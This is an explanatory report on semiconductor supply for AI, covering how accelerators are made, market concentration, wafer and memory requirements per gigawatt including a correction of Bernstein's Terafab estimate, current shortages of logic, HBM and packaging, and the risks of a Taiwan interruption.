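# Semiconductor supply security for AI: why developers consider owning chip plants and what it would take

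## How an AI chip is made and who controls each step

An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), built for the calculations that train and run AI models. AI developers buy or rent very large numbers of accelerators and depend on a few companies to make them. These companies make the chips in fabs, plants that form chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Some developers have therefore asked whether they should own fabs as well as buy chips, and SpaceX and Tesla have begun a project called Terafab to do so. A fab for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build.

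A fab carries out only some of the steps, however. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, traces how a typical Nvidia accelerator is made. Nvidia designs it with other firms' software. The Taiwanese company TSMC may make the compute die (a die is a single chip cut from a wafer), and one of three companies supplies the memory. TSMC's packaging process joins the two, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai build the servers.

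### Design

The designer decides what the chip must calculate and how data will move through it, describes the circuits in code, checks them in simulation and turns them into a physical layout of transistors and wires. The work ends at "tape-out", when the designer sends the layout to the manufacturer. According to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), this work costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months, even though most teams start from an existing design. The same paper describes an AI agent that took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running models, so design may become faster, but each wafer would still spend weeks in a fab.

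Nvidia dominates accelerator sales, and AMD is its main competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips for their own data centres, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators. All of these companies need design software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Marciniak points out that chipmakers have to qualify this software together with the libraries of ready-made circuits and the specifications of the manufacturing process. A finished layout is therefore tied to one manufacturer's process, and a designer that switches manufacturers must redo part of the work and verify the result again.

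### Wafer processing

The layout usually goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Inside the fab, machines build the circuit in layers. For each layer, they deposit a thin film on the wafer, cover it with a light-sensitive coating, project the pattern onto the coating, etch the film along the pattern, and clean and inspect the surface. Yinug writes in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, an article for the US Semiconductor Industry Association, that the process can take up to 1,400 steps. A wafer takes about 12 weeks on average to go through them, and 14 to 20 weeks on an advanced process.

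The fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this, called EUV scanners. The fab also needs deposition, etching and inspection machines from companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Each type does a different job, so extra machines of one type cannot make up for a lack of another. Some chips also require as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and a shortage of even a cheap one can stop production if only a few suppliers can make it pure enough.

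The leading-edge process is the newest generation of manufacturing technology in volume production, now the 3 and 2 nanometre class. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete at the leading edge, though Intel has mostly made its own products and is trying to win outside customers. TSMC is far ahead, with around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips (the chips that do the calculating), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

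Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, explains much of that lead. It is hard to keep high for accelerators because their dies are so large. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random with density *D* per square centimetre, and a die of area *A* has none with probability e^(−*DA*). At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre would yield about 90 per cent, and an accelerator die of eight square centimetres about 45 per cent. Designers recover some of the loss with spare circuits that can replace faulty ones, but a manufacturer with twice the defects still gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Reducing defects takes long practice on a particular process, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* cites this know-how, along with the cost of the plant, as the reason so few firms can do it.

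The industry usually measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. A company that needs more capacity than its fabs have must build more. Large sites consist of several fab modules, which the owner builds in phases. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) gave 18 to 24 months as the average time to construct a fab. In 2026 remarks quoted by SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp, which means raising output and yield to production level. By Wei's estimates, a fab started today would reach full production in three to five years.

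### High-bandwidth memory

A compute die sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so chipmakers place stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside it. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Each uses its own process and its own fabs, which are separate from the plants that make logic chips.

The amount of memory per accelerator has grown quickly. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, up from 141 on the earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about half of the four leading US designers' (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025, more than they spend on the processor.

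### Packaging, testing and the server

Advanced packaging joins logic chips and HBM into one accelerator. TSMC's main version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The packager places the logic chips and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that connects them with dense, short wiring. The packager then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to the circuit board. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space.

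A packaging fault is expensive because it wastes parts that already worked. As another illustration, if a package holds ten parts and each has a 99 per cent chance of being sound and properly joined, about one package in ten fails. Manufacturers therefore use probes to test each die while it is still on the wafer, package only those that pass, and then test the finished package. ASE Technology and Amkor are among the large companies that sell assembly and testing as a service.

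Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. More firms can do this work than can make the chip, though a missing network switch or cooling part can delay a rack whose accelerators are finished.

Assembly, packaging and testing add about six weeks, according to Yinug, for a total of up to 26 weeks from order to delivery. A guide from the trade association ECIA gives a similar range, from 12 weeks to more than six months. Both estimates cover chips in general, and a multi-die accelerator falls at the slow end. Nvidia has faced lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies. Processing alone does not take that long, and much of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for capacity.

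Every accelerator needs all of these steps, so the step with the least capacity limits total output. This step is the binding constraint, and it changes over time. According to Epoch AI, it shifted from packaging to HBM during 2025.

### How concentrated each step is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares, so it ranges from near zero for a market with many tiny suppliers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

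Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | Calculation from traffic on one platform |
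| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | Analysts' estimate (TrendForce) |
| HBM | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | Analysts' estimate (Counterpoint Research) |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Analysts' estimate (TrendForce) |
| EUV scanners | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | True by construction: one maker |
| Leading-edge logic fabs | 92% (Taiwan) | none given | Country share only |

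The market for frontier models, which draws most public concern about monopoly, is the least concentrated in the table. It is as concentrated as a market split among nearly nine equal-sized firms, compared with 2.4 for HBM and 1.2 for advanced packaging.

These numbers are approximate. The packaging score is 90 squared, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that a source does not list individually. It rests entirely on one analyst firm's estimate of TSMC's share. If the true share were 80 per cent, the score would fall to about 6,400, still more than three times the threshold. The figure for frontier models is the least reliable. It comes from a single day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, and its traffic may differ greatly from the market as a whole. Akimitsu has no firm-level index for leading-edge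 fabs, but if TSMC's share is about 90 per cent, the same calculation gives at least 8,100.

Akimitsu separates two ways a high-scoring input can harm a buyer, a price rise and a loss of supply, which the score alone does not distinguish. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. For gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, θ is close to zero and a price rise hardly matters. The danger is a loss of supply, since nobody can make the chip without it. Buyers of HBM face both dangers, because HBM makes up two-thirds of component cost and a 10 per cent rise in its price adds between 6 and 7 per cent to the component bill.

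### Why most chip designers own no fab

Chip companies once commonly designed and made their own products. TSMC, founded in 1987, offered to make chips that other companies designed, and this offer became more attractive as each generation of fab cost more than the last. A fab costs nearly as much to own half empty as full, and the industry regards a fab as full only above 80 per cent utilisation. Few designers sell enough chips to fill a leading-edge fab year after year, but a foundry such as TSMC can fill one by pooling orders from many designers. The result is the "fabless" model, in which a company designs and sells chips and pays others to make them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all obtain their accelerators this way.

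AMD used to manufacture its own processor designs in two fabs in Dresden, competing with the much larger Intel. In October 2008, AMD (2008) announced that it would concentrate on design and move the fabs into a new company formed with ATIC, an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. AMD explained that leading chip companies were leaving manufacturing because capital and research costs had become too high. ATIC would initially invest $2.1 billion, putting $1.4 billion into the new company and paying $700 million to AMD. It would commit a further $3.6 billion to $6 billion over five years to expand the fabs and build another in New York State. The new company would take over about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt, and AMD would keep 44.4 per cent of its shares.

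The transaction closed on 2 March 2009, and the company took the name GlobalFoundries two days later. The supply agreement summarised in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2009) required AMD to buy all its microprocessors from GlobalFoundries, with limited exceptions, and later a rising percentage of its graphics chips. AMD gave up its last shares three years later, and Burt (*AMD Sheds Remaining Interest in Globalfoundries*, 2012) reported that AMD could now make fuller use of other foundries such as TSMC.

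GlobalFoundries needed a manufacturing process as well as buildings and machines, and it joined an IBM-led alliance whose members developed processes jointly. A fab owner without its own process can also seek a process licence, which provides permission and technical help to use another company's process.

### The argument for owning a plant

An AI developer that built a fab would be doing the opposite of what AMD did. Building one would be a form of vertical integration, which means owning a stage of production instead of buying from a supplier. The argument for it has four premises.

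1. AI development needs fast-growing compute. The four leading US designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceX told prospective shareholders that its plans for AI in orbit require "significantly more" AI chips than it can currently get, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI*.
2. The supply of chips is concentrated and slow to expand. One company makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips and performs about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging, three make the memory, and a new fab needs three to five years to reach full production.
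3. Contracts cannot guarantee supply. Nvidia has paid premiums and deposits and signed long-term agreements, and in its annual report it still warns investors of a "lack of guaranteed supply" and of foundries that might put other customers' orders first.
4. An owned plant can guarantee it. The owner decides what the plant makes, and no other customer can outbid it for the output.

If all four are true, a developer whose plans depend on compute has reason to own a plant.

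## Turning a compute plan into wafers, memory and packages

AI developers usually state a compute plan in gigawatts, the electrical power that the finished servers will draw, but chipmakers measure a fab's output in wafers. To find out how much of its plan an owned fab would cover, a developer has to convert gigawatts into wafers. It also has to work out how much memory and packaging the plan requires, because a logic fab supplies neither.

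### From gigawatts to dies

A server rack that draws 120 kilowatts and holds 72 Nvidia accelerators uses about 1.67 kilowatts per accelerator, including each one's share of the rack's ordinary processors (CPUs), switches and memory. One gigawatt of rack power therefore runs about 600,000 accelerators. Some plans instead state the power of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. If a site draws 1.2 times as much power as its racks, one gigawatt runs only 500,000 accelerators. The calculations below use rack power.

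Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin accelerators, its current generations, each have two large compute dies. The 600,000 accelerators thus need 1.2 million working dies.

Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some of the silicon at the edge goes to waste. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, engineers commonly approximate the number of whole dies as

*N* ≈ π*d*² / (4*A*) − π*d* / √(2*A*)

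The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 825 mm² die, which is close to the largest a scanner can print in one exposure, the terms are 85.7 and 23.2, leaving about 62 candidate dies.

### From candidate dies to usable ones

The simple yield model from the previous section, the Poisson model, gives the share of dies with no defects. At the same defect density *D* of 0.1 per square centimetre, 44 per cent of these dies pass, or about 27 per wafer. One gigawatt would then need about 44,000 wafers for its compute dies alone.

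Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects. A common refinement of the yield formula is (1 + *DA*/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α at 2, the yield rises to 50 per cent.

Manufacturers gain more by selling partly defective dies. In the Poisson model, 36 per cent of the dies have exactly one defect and 20 per cent have two or more. Most of an accelerator die consists of many copies of the same computing unit, and the maker can switch off a faulty copy. Nvidia's full H100 die, for example, has 144 such units, and the product uses at most 132. If these units cover 70 per cent of the die and the maker can sell every die whose only defect falls among them, the usable share rises from 44 to 69 per cent, or 43 dies per wafer. The gigawatt then needs about 28,000 wafers.

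In the same calculation, an inexperienced fab with twice the defects, or 0.2 per square centimetre, could use only 41 per cent of its dies even with the rescue. It would have to process about two-thirds more wafers to make the same number of accelerators.

### Memory and packages

An Nvidia B300 carries its 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks of 12 memory dies. A gigawatt of these accelerators needs 4.8 million stacks, or 58 million memory dies. If each die measures 120 mm², the formula gives 528 candidate dies per wafer. The memory maker loses some dies when it processes the wafer and more when it bonds the stack, since one bad layer can ruin the other eleven. If 80 per cent survive each stage, a wafer provides about 340 usable dies. The gigawatt then needs about 170,000 memory wafers, six times as many as the compute dies need.

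HBM also takes much more silicon per bit than commodity DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that a bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity. They expect the ratio to approach four with the new HBM4 generation.

To calculate how many CoWoS wafers it needs for packaging, the developer divides the number of accelerators by the number of packages that fit on one wafer. Losses at this stage are small, with TSMC's packaging yield above 98 per cent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). But packages are growing. TSMC already produces packages with five times the area that a scanner can print in one exposure and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report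 on the company's October earnings call. A 300 mm wafer would hold fewer than six of the largest version. Packaging capacity measured in wafers must therefore grow faster than the number of accelerators.

### Bernstein's estimate for a terawatt

SpaceX and Tesla have a far larger plan for Terafab, which they want to produce enough chips each year to draw one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power. In March 2026, the research firm Bernstein calculated how many wafers and fabs this would take, and its conversion is the most widely quoted.

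Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* reports an estimate that one terawatt of compute a year would require 22.4 million GPU wafers, 2.716 million CPU wafers and 15.824 million HBM wafers. One gigawatt would therefore need 22,400 GPU wafers and 2,716 CPU wafers, or about 25,000 logic wafers in total. Tom's Hardware says a modern leading-edge fab module typically starts 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. By this estimate, one module could supply the logic for about 9.6 gigawatts a year.

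The published fab count does not follow from these numbers. Bernstein assumed that each fab would start 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year, and arrived at 142 to 358 fabs. The three wafer counts add up to 40.9 million a year, which would fill only 68 fabs of that size.

The likely explanation is that the HBM figure is monthly. Wallstreetcn's *Bernstein "Pours Cold Water"* (2026) reports that Bernstein put the requirement at 7 million to 18 million wafer starts a month, mostly for HBM. Adding 15.824 million HBM wafers a month to the 2.09 million logic wafers gives 17.92 million. Dividing that by 50,000 gives 358, which matches Bernstein's upper figure. The lower figure of 142 corresponds to 7.1 million wafers a month and is presumably based on racks with less memory.

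The size of a memory die supports the same explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims* gives 600 kilowatts as the rack power for Rubin Ultra, a planned Nvidia generation. In Nvidia's original design, that rack had 144 packages, each with four compute dies and 16 HBM stacks. A terawatt of these racks would contain 3.8 billion stacks and, at 12 layers each, 46 billion memory dies. Making that many from 15.8 million wafers would require 2,900 good dies per wafer, each smaller than 25 mm², but actual HBM dies are several times larger. Stacy Rasgon, who led the Bernstein team, has also said that HBM probably makes up 85 per cent or more of the silicon in an AI package, according to Fireside Alpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*. Memory accounts for 88 per cent of Bernstein's wafers if the HBM figure is monthly, compared with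 39 per cent if it is annual.

With the correction, one gigawatt needs about 190,000 HBM wafers, rather than the 15,800 that the annual reading gives. A logic module that supplies 9.6 gigawatts a year therefore needs about 150,000 memory wafers a month, the entire output of a typical large DRAM fab. Tom's Hardware calculated that the full terawatt would need nine memory fabs of that size, before yield losses, but the corrected number is about 105.

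Tom's Hardware also calculated that the terawatt needs 105 logic modules, and raised this to 126 to allow for an 80 per cent yield. The article seems to have added 20 per cent when it should have divided by 0.8, which gives 131.

More seriously, applying an 80 per cent yield counts the loss twice, because Bernstein's wafer counts already include it. A terawatt of Rubin Ultra racks contains 960 million compute dies, so each of the 22.4 million wafers would have to provide 43 working dies, or 69 per cent of its 62 candidates. A new manufacturer might well have a lower yield than Bernstein assumed, but the number of modules should then be multiplied by the ratio of Bernstein's yield to the manufacturer's. At the 41 per cent yield in the earlier example, 105 modules would become about 175.

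Bernstein put the world's installed capacity for memory and the most advanced logic at about 5 million wafers a month, less than a third of the 17.9 million in its upper estimate for the terawatt. It called its numbers "very rough", and they leave out networking, optical and power chips. The hardware may also change. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relays a report that Rubin Ultra will keep two compute dies per package because four are too hard to package. This would change the number of packages, but the number of logic wafers would stay about the same if each die drew the same power.

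### How much one module could supply

Other estimates of the logic wafers needed per gigawatt are higher. UBS analysts, as reported by the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, calculated that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra takes about 3,500 foundry wafers a month (2,300 for accelerators, 500 for CPUs and 700 for network chips), plus 2,300 CoWoS wafers a month. For a gigawatt of Google's TPU v7p, they estimated 4,900 wafers a month on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 podcast interview that a gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 DRAM wafers.

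The table converts these estimates to a year's production. The last column assumes that one module with 20,000 wafer starts per month could make every logic chip, although some use older processes.

| Estimate | Hardware | Logic wafers per GW | Memory wafers per GW | GW a year from one module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, HBM figure read as monthly | Rubin Ultra | 25,000 | 190,000 | 9.6 |
| UBS | Blackwell Ultra | 42,000 | none given | 5.7 |
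| UBS | TPU v7p | 59,000 | none given | 4.1 |
| Patel | Rubin | 61,000 | 170,000 | 3.9 |

The two memory estimates nearly agree, which is further evidence that Bernstein's HBM figure is monthly. The logic estimates differ by a factor of more than two. Network chips explain part of the gap, because Bernstein leaves them out and Patel expects most of Nvidia's network chips to move to 3 nanometres with Rubin. Different yields and rack designs presumably explain much of the rest. A developer should therefore expect 4 to 10 gigawatts a year from a module, with Bernstein's figure at the optimistic end.

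Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. That would take 6 to 14 such modules at full output and 740,000 to 820,000 memory wafers a month.

### What limited output in 2025

A new logic module adds accelerators only if logic is the bottleneck, which it apparently was not in 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks.

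Epoch AI estimated the supply of each component and compared it with what the four designers' chips would have consumed. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3 to 5 nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up to include other foundries, which gave 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, it used the memory maker Micron's estimates of the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used outside estimates, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. It also accounted for lead times, since a logic die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about eight weeks before shipment.

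To estimate demand, it worked out chip sales from company revenue and converted them using estimated die sizes, yields and memory contents. It repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The shares are therefore estimates, though an error large enough to close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent seems very unlikely.

Hardly anyone except accelerator designers buys HBM or CoWoS, so their share would be high even if suppliers had spare capacity, and a 90 per cent share does not by itself prove a shortage. Their 12 per cent share of advanced logic is more informative, because it meant foundries could still shift capacity from phones and PCs to accelerators. Packaging suppliers could not do the same, because their lines served almost no one else.

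The amount of logic involved was also small. Twelve per cent of Epoch AI's total is about 400,000 wafers, less than two modules with 20,000 wafer starts per month each produce in a year. According to Epoch AI, logic dies made up only 13 to 14 per cent of the four designers' spending on components. A developer that had owned a fab in 2025 would have had more compute dies but could not have finished more accelerators without also securing HBM and packaging.

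### What is short in late 2026

Logic has since become scarce too. In 2026, the main accelerator families converged on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which until then had mostly been used for phone and PC chips. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI chips, including CPUs and network chips for AI servers, would take just under 60 per cent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space, the filtered factory floor where they stand.

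Some wafers could still be moved from phone chips to AI chips. According to the same analysis, if TSMC moved a quarter of phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs, provided there was enough HBM and packaging for them.

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in March that capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, was tight but easing, because TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply by September. TSMC was also considering raising CoWoS prices by 20 per cent, according to *TSMC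 reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware). The later reports suggest that packaging did not ease as much as SemiAnalysis had expected.

Packaging capacity can recover faster than logic capacity, though. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), while a fab takes two to three years to build. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts CoWoS capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly double the level a year earlier, and reports that TSMC plans 260,000 by 2028.

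On its October earnings call, TSMC said demand still exceeded supply, even after it had checked whether customers would have the power, data centres and money to use the chips. It expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Wei was less definite about the longer run. He said customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, so it was impossible to tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC benefits when investors believe demand is strong, but it also bears the cost of any idle fab, and it is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion and equipment this year.

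That spending will add supply sooner than any new entrant could. TSMC plans to double its 2-nanometre output in 2027. It has brought forward the start of production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028, according to 张. Wei estimates that a new fab takes three to five years to reach full production, so one begun now would get there between late 2029 and late 2031. Its owner would be betting that logic chips will still be scarce then.

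Memory is the other serious shortage. Until recently, memory makers earned more on HBM than on commodity DRAM, but Chiam and colleagues found that DRAM prices had risen so steeply that the difference had disappeared or even reversed. Accelerator designers would therefore have to pay more for HBM to draw wafers away from ordinary memory. Bernstein expects the price of HBM4 to triple to $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin accelerator would cost about $15,000. Demand is also spreading beyond Nvidia. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* forecasts a 35-fold rise in HBM demand from chips that cloud companies design for themselves.

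In late 2026, logic wafers, memory and packaging are all in short supply. Logic at 3 nanometres is probably the binding constraint and HBM is close behind, so a developer that secured only more logic would soon run short of HBM.

### Whether chips will limit scaling before 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, concludes that the largest models can probably keep scaling at current rates until 2030 despite significant constraints on chip production, if investment continues. Production trends would allow a training run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by the end of the decade. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes nearly the same claim and adds that current growth requires only a 10,000-fold increase, which leaves a tenfold margin.

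The conclusion dates from January 2025, when accelerators accounted for only a small part of advanced logic, and the February 2026 edition repeated it before most of this year's evidence of shortage appeared. The forecast could still hold despite the shortage, because it concerns the largest training runs and relies on leading companies "capturing large fractions of the AI chip stock". A few of them can keep growing at the expense of everyone else.

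Patel estimates that the EUV scanners likely to exist in 2030 could support at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, if every scanner worked on them. That is roughly ten times Bernstein's estimate of current supply. Altman's 52 gigawatts would take about a quarter of that 2030 maximum, while Terafab's terawatt would exceed it fivefold.

Neither forecast shows that a particular developer will get its chips. According to Patel, Google realised in late 2025 that it needed many more TPUs and asked TSMC for more capacity, but TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026.

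## How chip supply could fail

A developer can lose access to chips through a shortage, an interruption or a denial. In a shortage, the fabs run normally but other buyers get the output. In an interruption, production or shipping stops. In a denial, a government or supplier refuses to sell to a particular buyer. A deposit or an early order helps in a shortage, but it cannot restart a fab that has no electricity. To withstand an interruption, a developer needs a stockpile of chips or a second source somewhere else. To withstand a denial, it needs a source that the refusing party cannot block.

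### Shortage

A shortage begins when demand grows faster than chipmakers can build fabs. Prices rise, but price alone does not determine who gets chips, because chipmakers also choose which customers to supply.

When capacity is short, foundries largely limit how much each customer can buy rather than sell to the highest bidder. TSMC could offer Google little extra capacity for 2026, and money was presumably not the obstacle. Because a foundry has to fill a new fab for years after a shortage ends, it has reason to favour customers that order early and whose forecasts it trusts, which leaves a new customer with a late order in the weakest position.

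Memory makers choose which product to make and then which customers to supply. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have all favoured HBM over ordinary DRAM, and the largest technology companies over other buyers. Data centres will take roughly 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

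Samsung is now writing this order of priority into its contracts. It plans to commit 60 to 70 per cent of its memory capacity to binding multi-year agreements, as Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung*. By November it had signed ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. Asztalos (2026) cites a Korean report in *Továbbra sem látszik a memóriaválság vége*, based on industry sources, that Samsung has already sold most of its output for 2027 to 2029.

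Contracts that guarantee supply shift a shortage onto the buyers without them. Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100 units, customers want 110, and contracts cover 65. Contract customers receive all 65. The other buyers want 45 units and get 35, a shortfall of 22 per cent, compared with 9 per cent across all customers.

Makers of phones, laptops and cars have felt the current shortage first. Carmakers have few alternatives because qualifying a new part takes a long time. Small AI developers suffer before large ones, as do universities. Some buyers respond by hoarding chips, which makes the shortage worse, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*.

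The memory shortage will probably last for years. A new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production, and memory makers are wary of overbuilding because prices have collapsed after earlier booms. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028. In October, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reported the same outlook from both companies. Memory makers benefit when customers believe this forecast, because worried customers sign long contracts. But Intel's chief executive, whose company does not sell DRAM, also saw no relief before 2028.

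### Interruption in Taiwan

An interruption in Taiwan would do the most damage. Using 2024 capacity data, Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan has 62 per cent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31 per cent for less advanced ones, in an analysis republished in February by Insurance Journal (2026). Akimitsu's figure of 92 per cent for leading-edge logic rests on research from 2021, so it is probably out of date. But the 62 per cent figure understates the dependence on Taiwan for accelerators, because Samsung and Intel own part of the capacity elsewhere and make few of the leading accelerators.

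The dependence on Taiwan extends beyond fabs. Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers rely on 150 supply partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026).

**Earthquakes.** A fab's machines align patterns to within a few nanometres, so shaking can ruin the wafers inside them even if the building is undamaged. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC scrapped some wafers, but it reported that more than 70 per cent of its machines were working again within ten hours and all of them within three days. Damage from a stronger earthquake closer to the main fabs could take much longer to repair.

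Akimitsu cites research that traced the effects of Japan's 2011 earthquake through the affected companies' customers and suppliers and found a sizeable loss for the whole economy. Akimitsu also cites a study that found natural disasters hurt a supplier's customers most when they buy a specialised input that is hard to replace. An accelerator die is an extreme example of such an input, because its layout is tied to one manufacturer's process.

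A fuel shortage in Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging any plants. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, and natural gas, which generates about half of its electricity, is difficult to store in large amounts. Fabs need continuous power for their pumps, air filters and machines. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned in July 2026 that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the global economy. Taiwan's economy ministry rejected the warning and said the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

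**Blockade.** China could begin with a milder step than a military blockade, such as having its coast guard inspect cargo under a new customs rule. A full blockade would stop chips from leaving Taiwan and fuel, chemicals and spare parts from arriving. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories elsewhere would run out within weeks. If the fabs had stood idle for lack of inputs, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended.

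In an invasion of Taiwan, missiles could hit fabs by accident, because many military targets are close to economic centres. Cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' power and water, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege. Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible, but the loss of chips would last far longer if the fabs were destroyed, because a new fab takes three to five years to reach full production.

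Companies that need TSMC's newest processes and hold little stock would suffer first. Apple could lose more than 90 per cent of its iPhone sales. The PC market would lose less, 30 to 40 per cent of its revenue, partly because Intel makes many of its own processors. AI developers could keep running the accelerators they already have, but most of their expansion would stop.

### What an interruption would cost

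Bloomberg Economics modelled the loss of GDP in the first year of several scenarios.

| Scenario | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% (assumed) |
| Full blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | none given |

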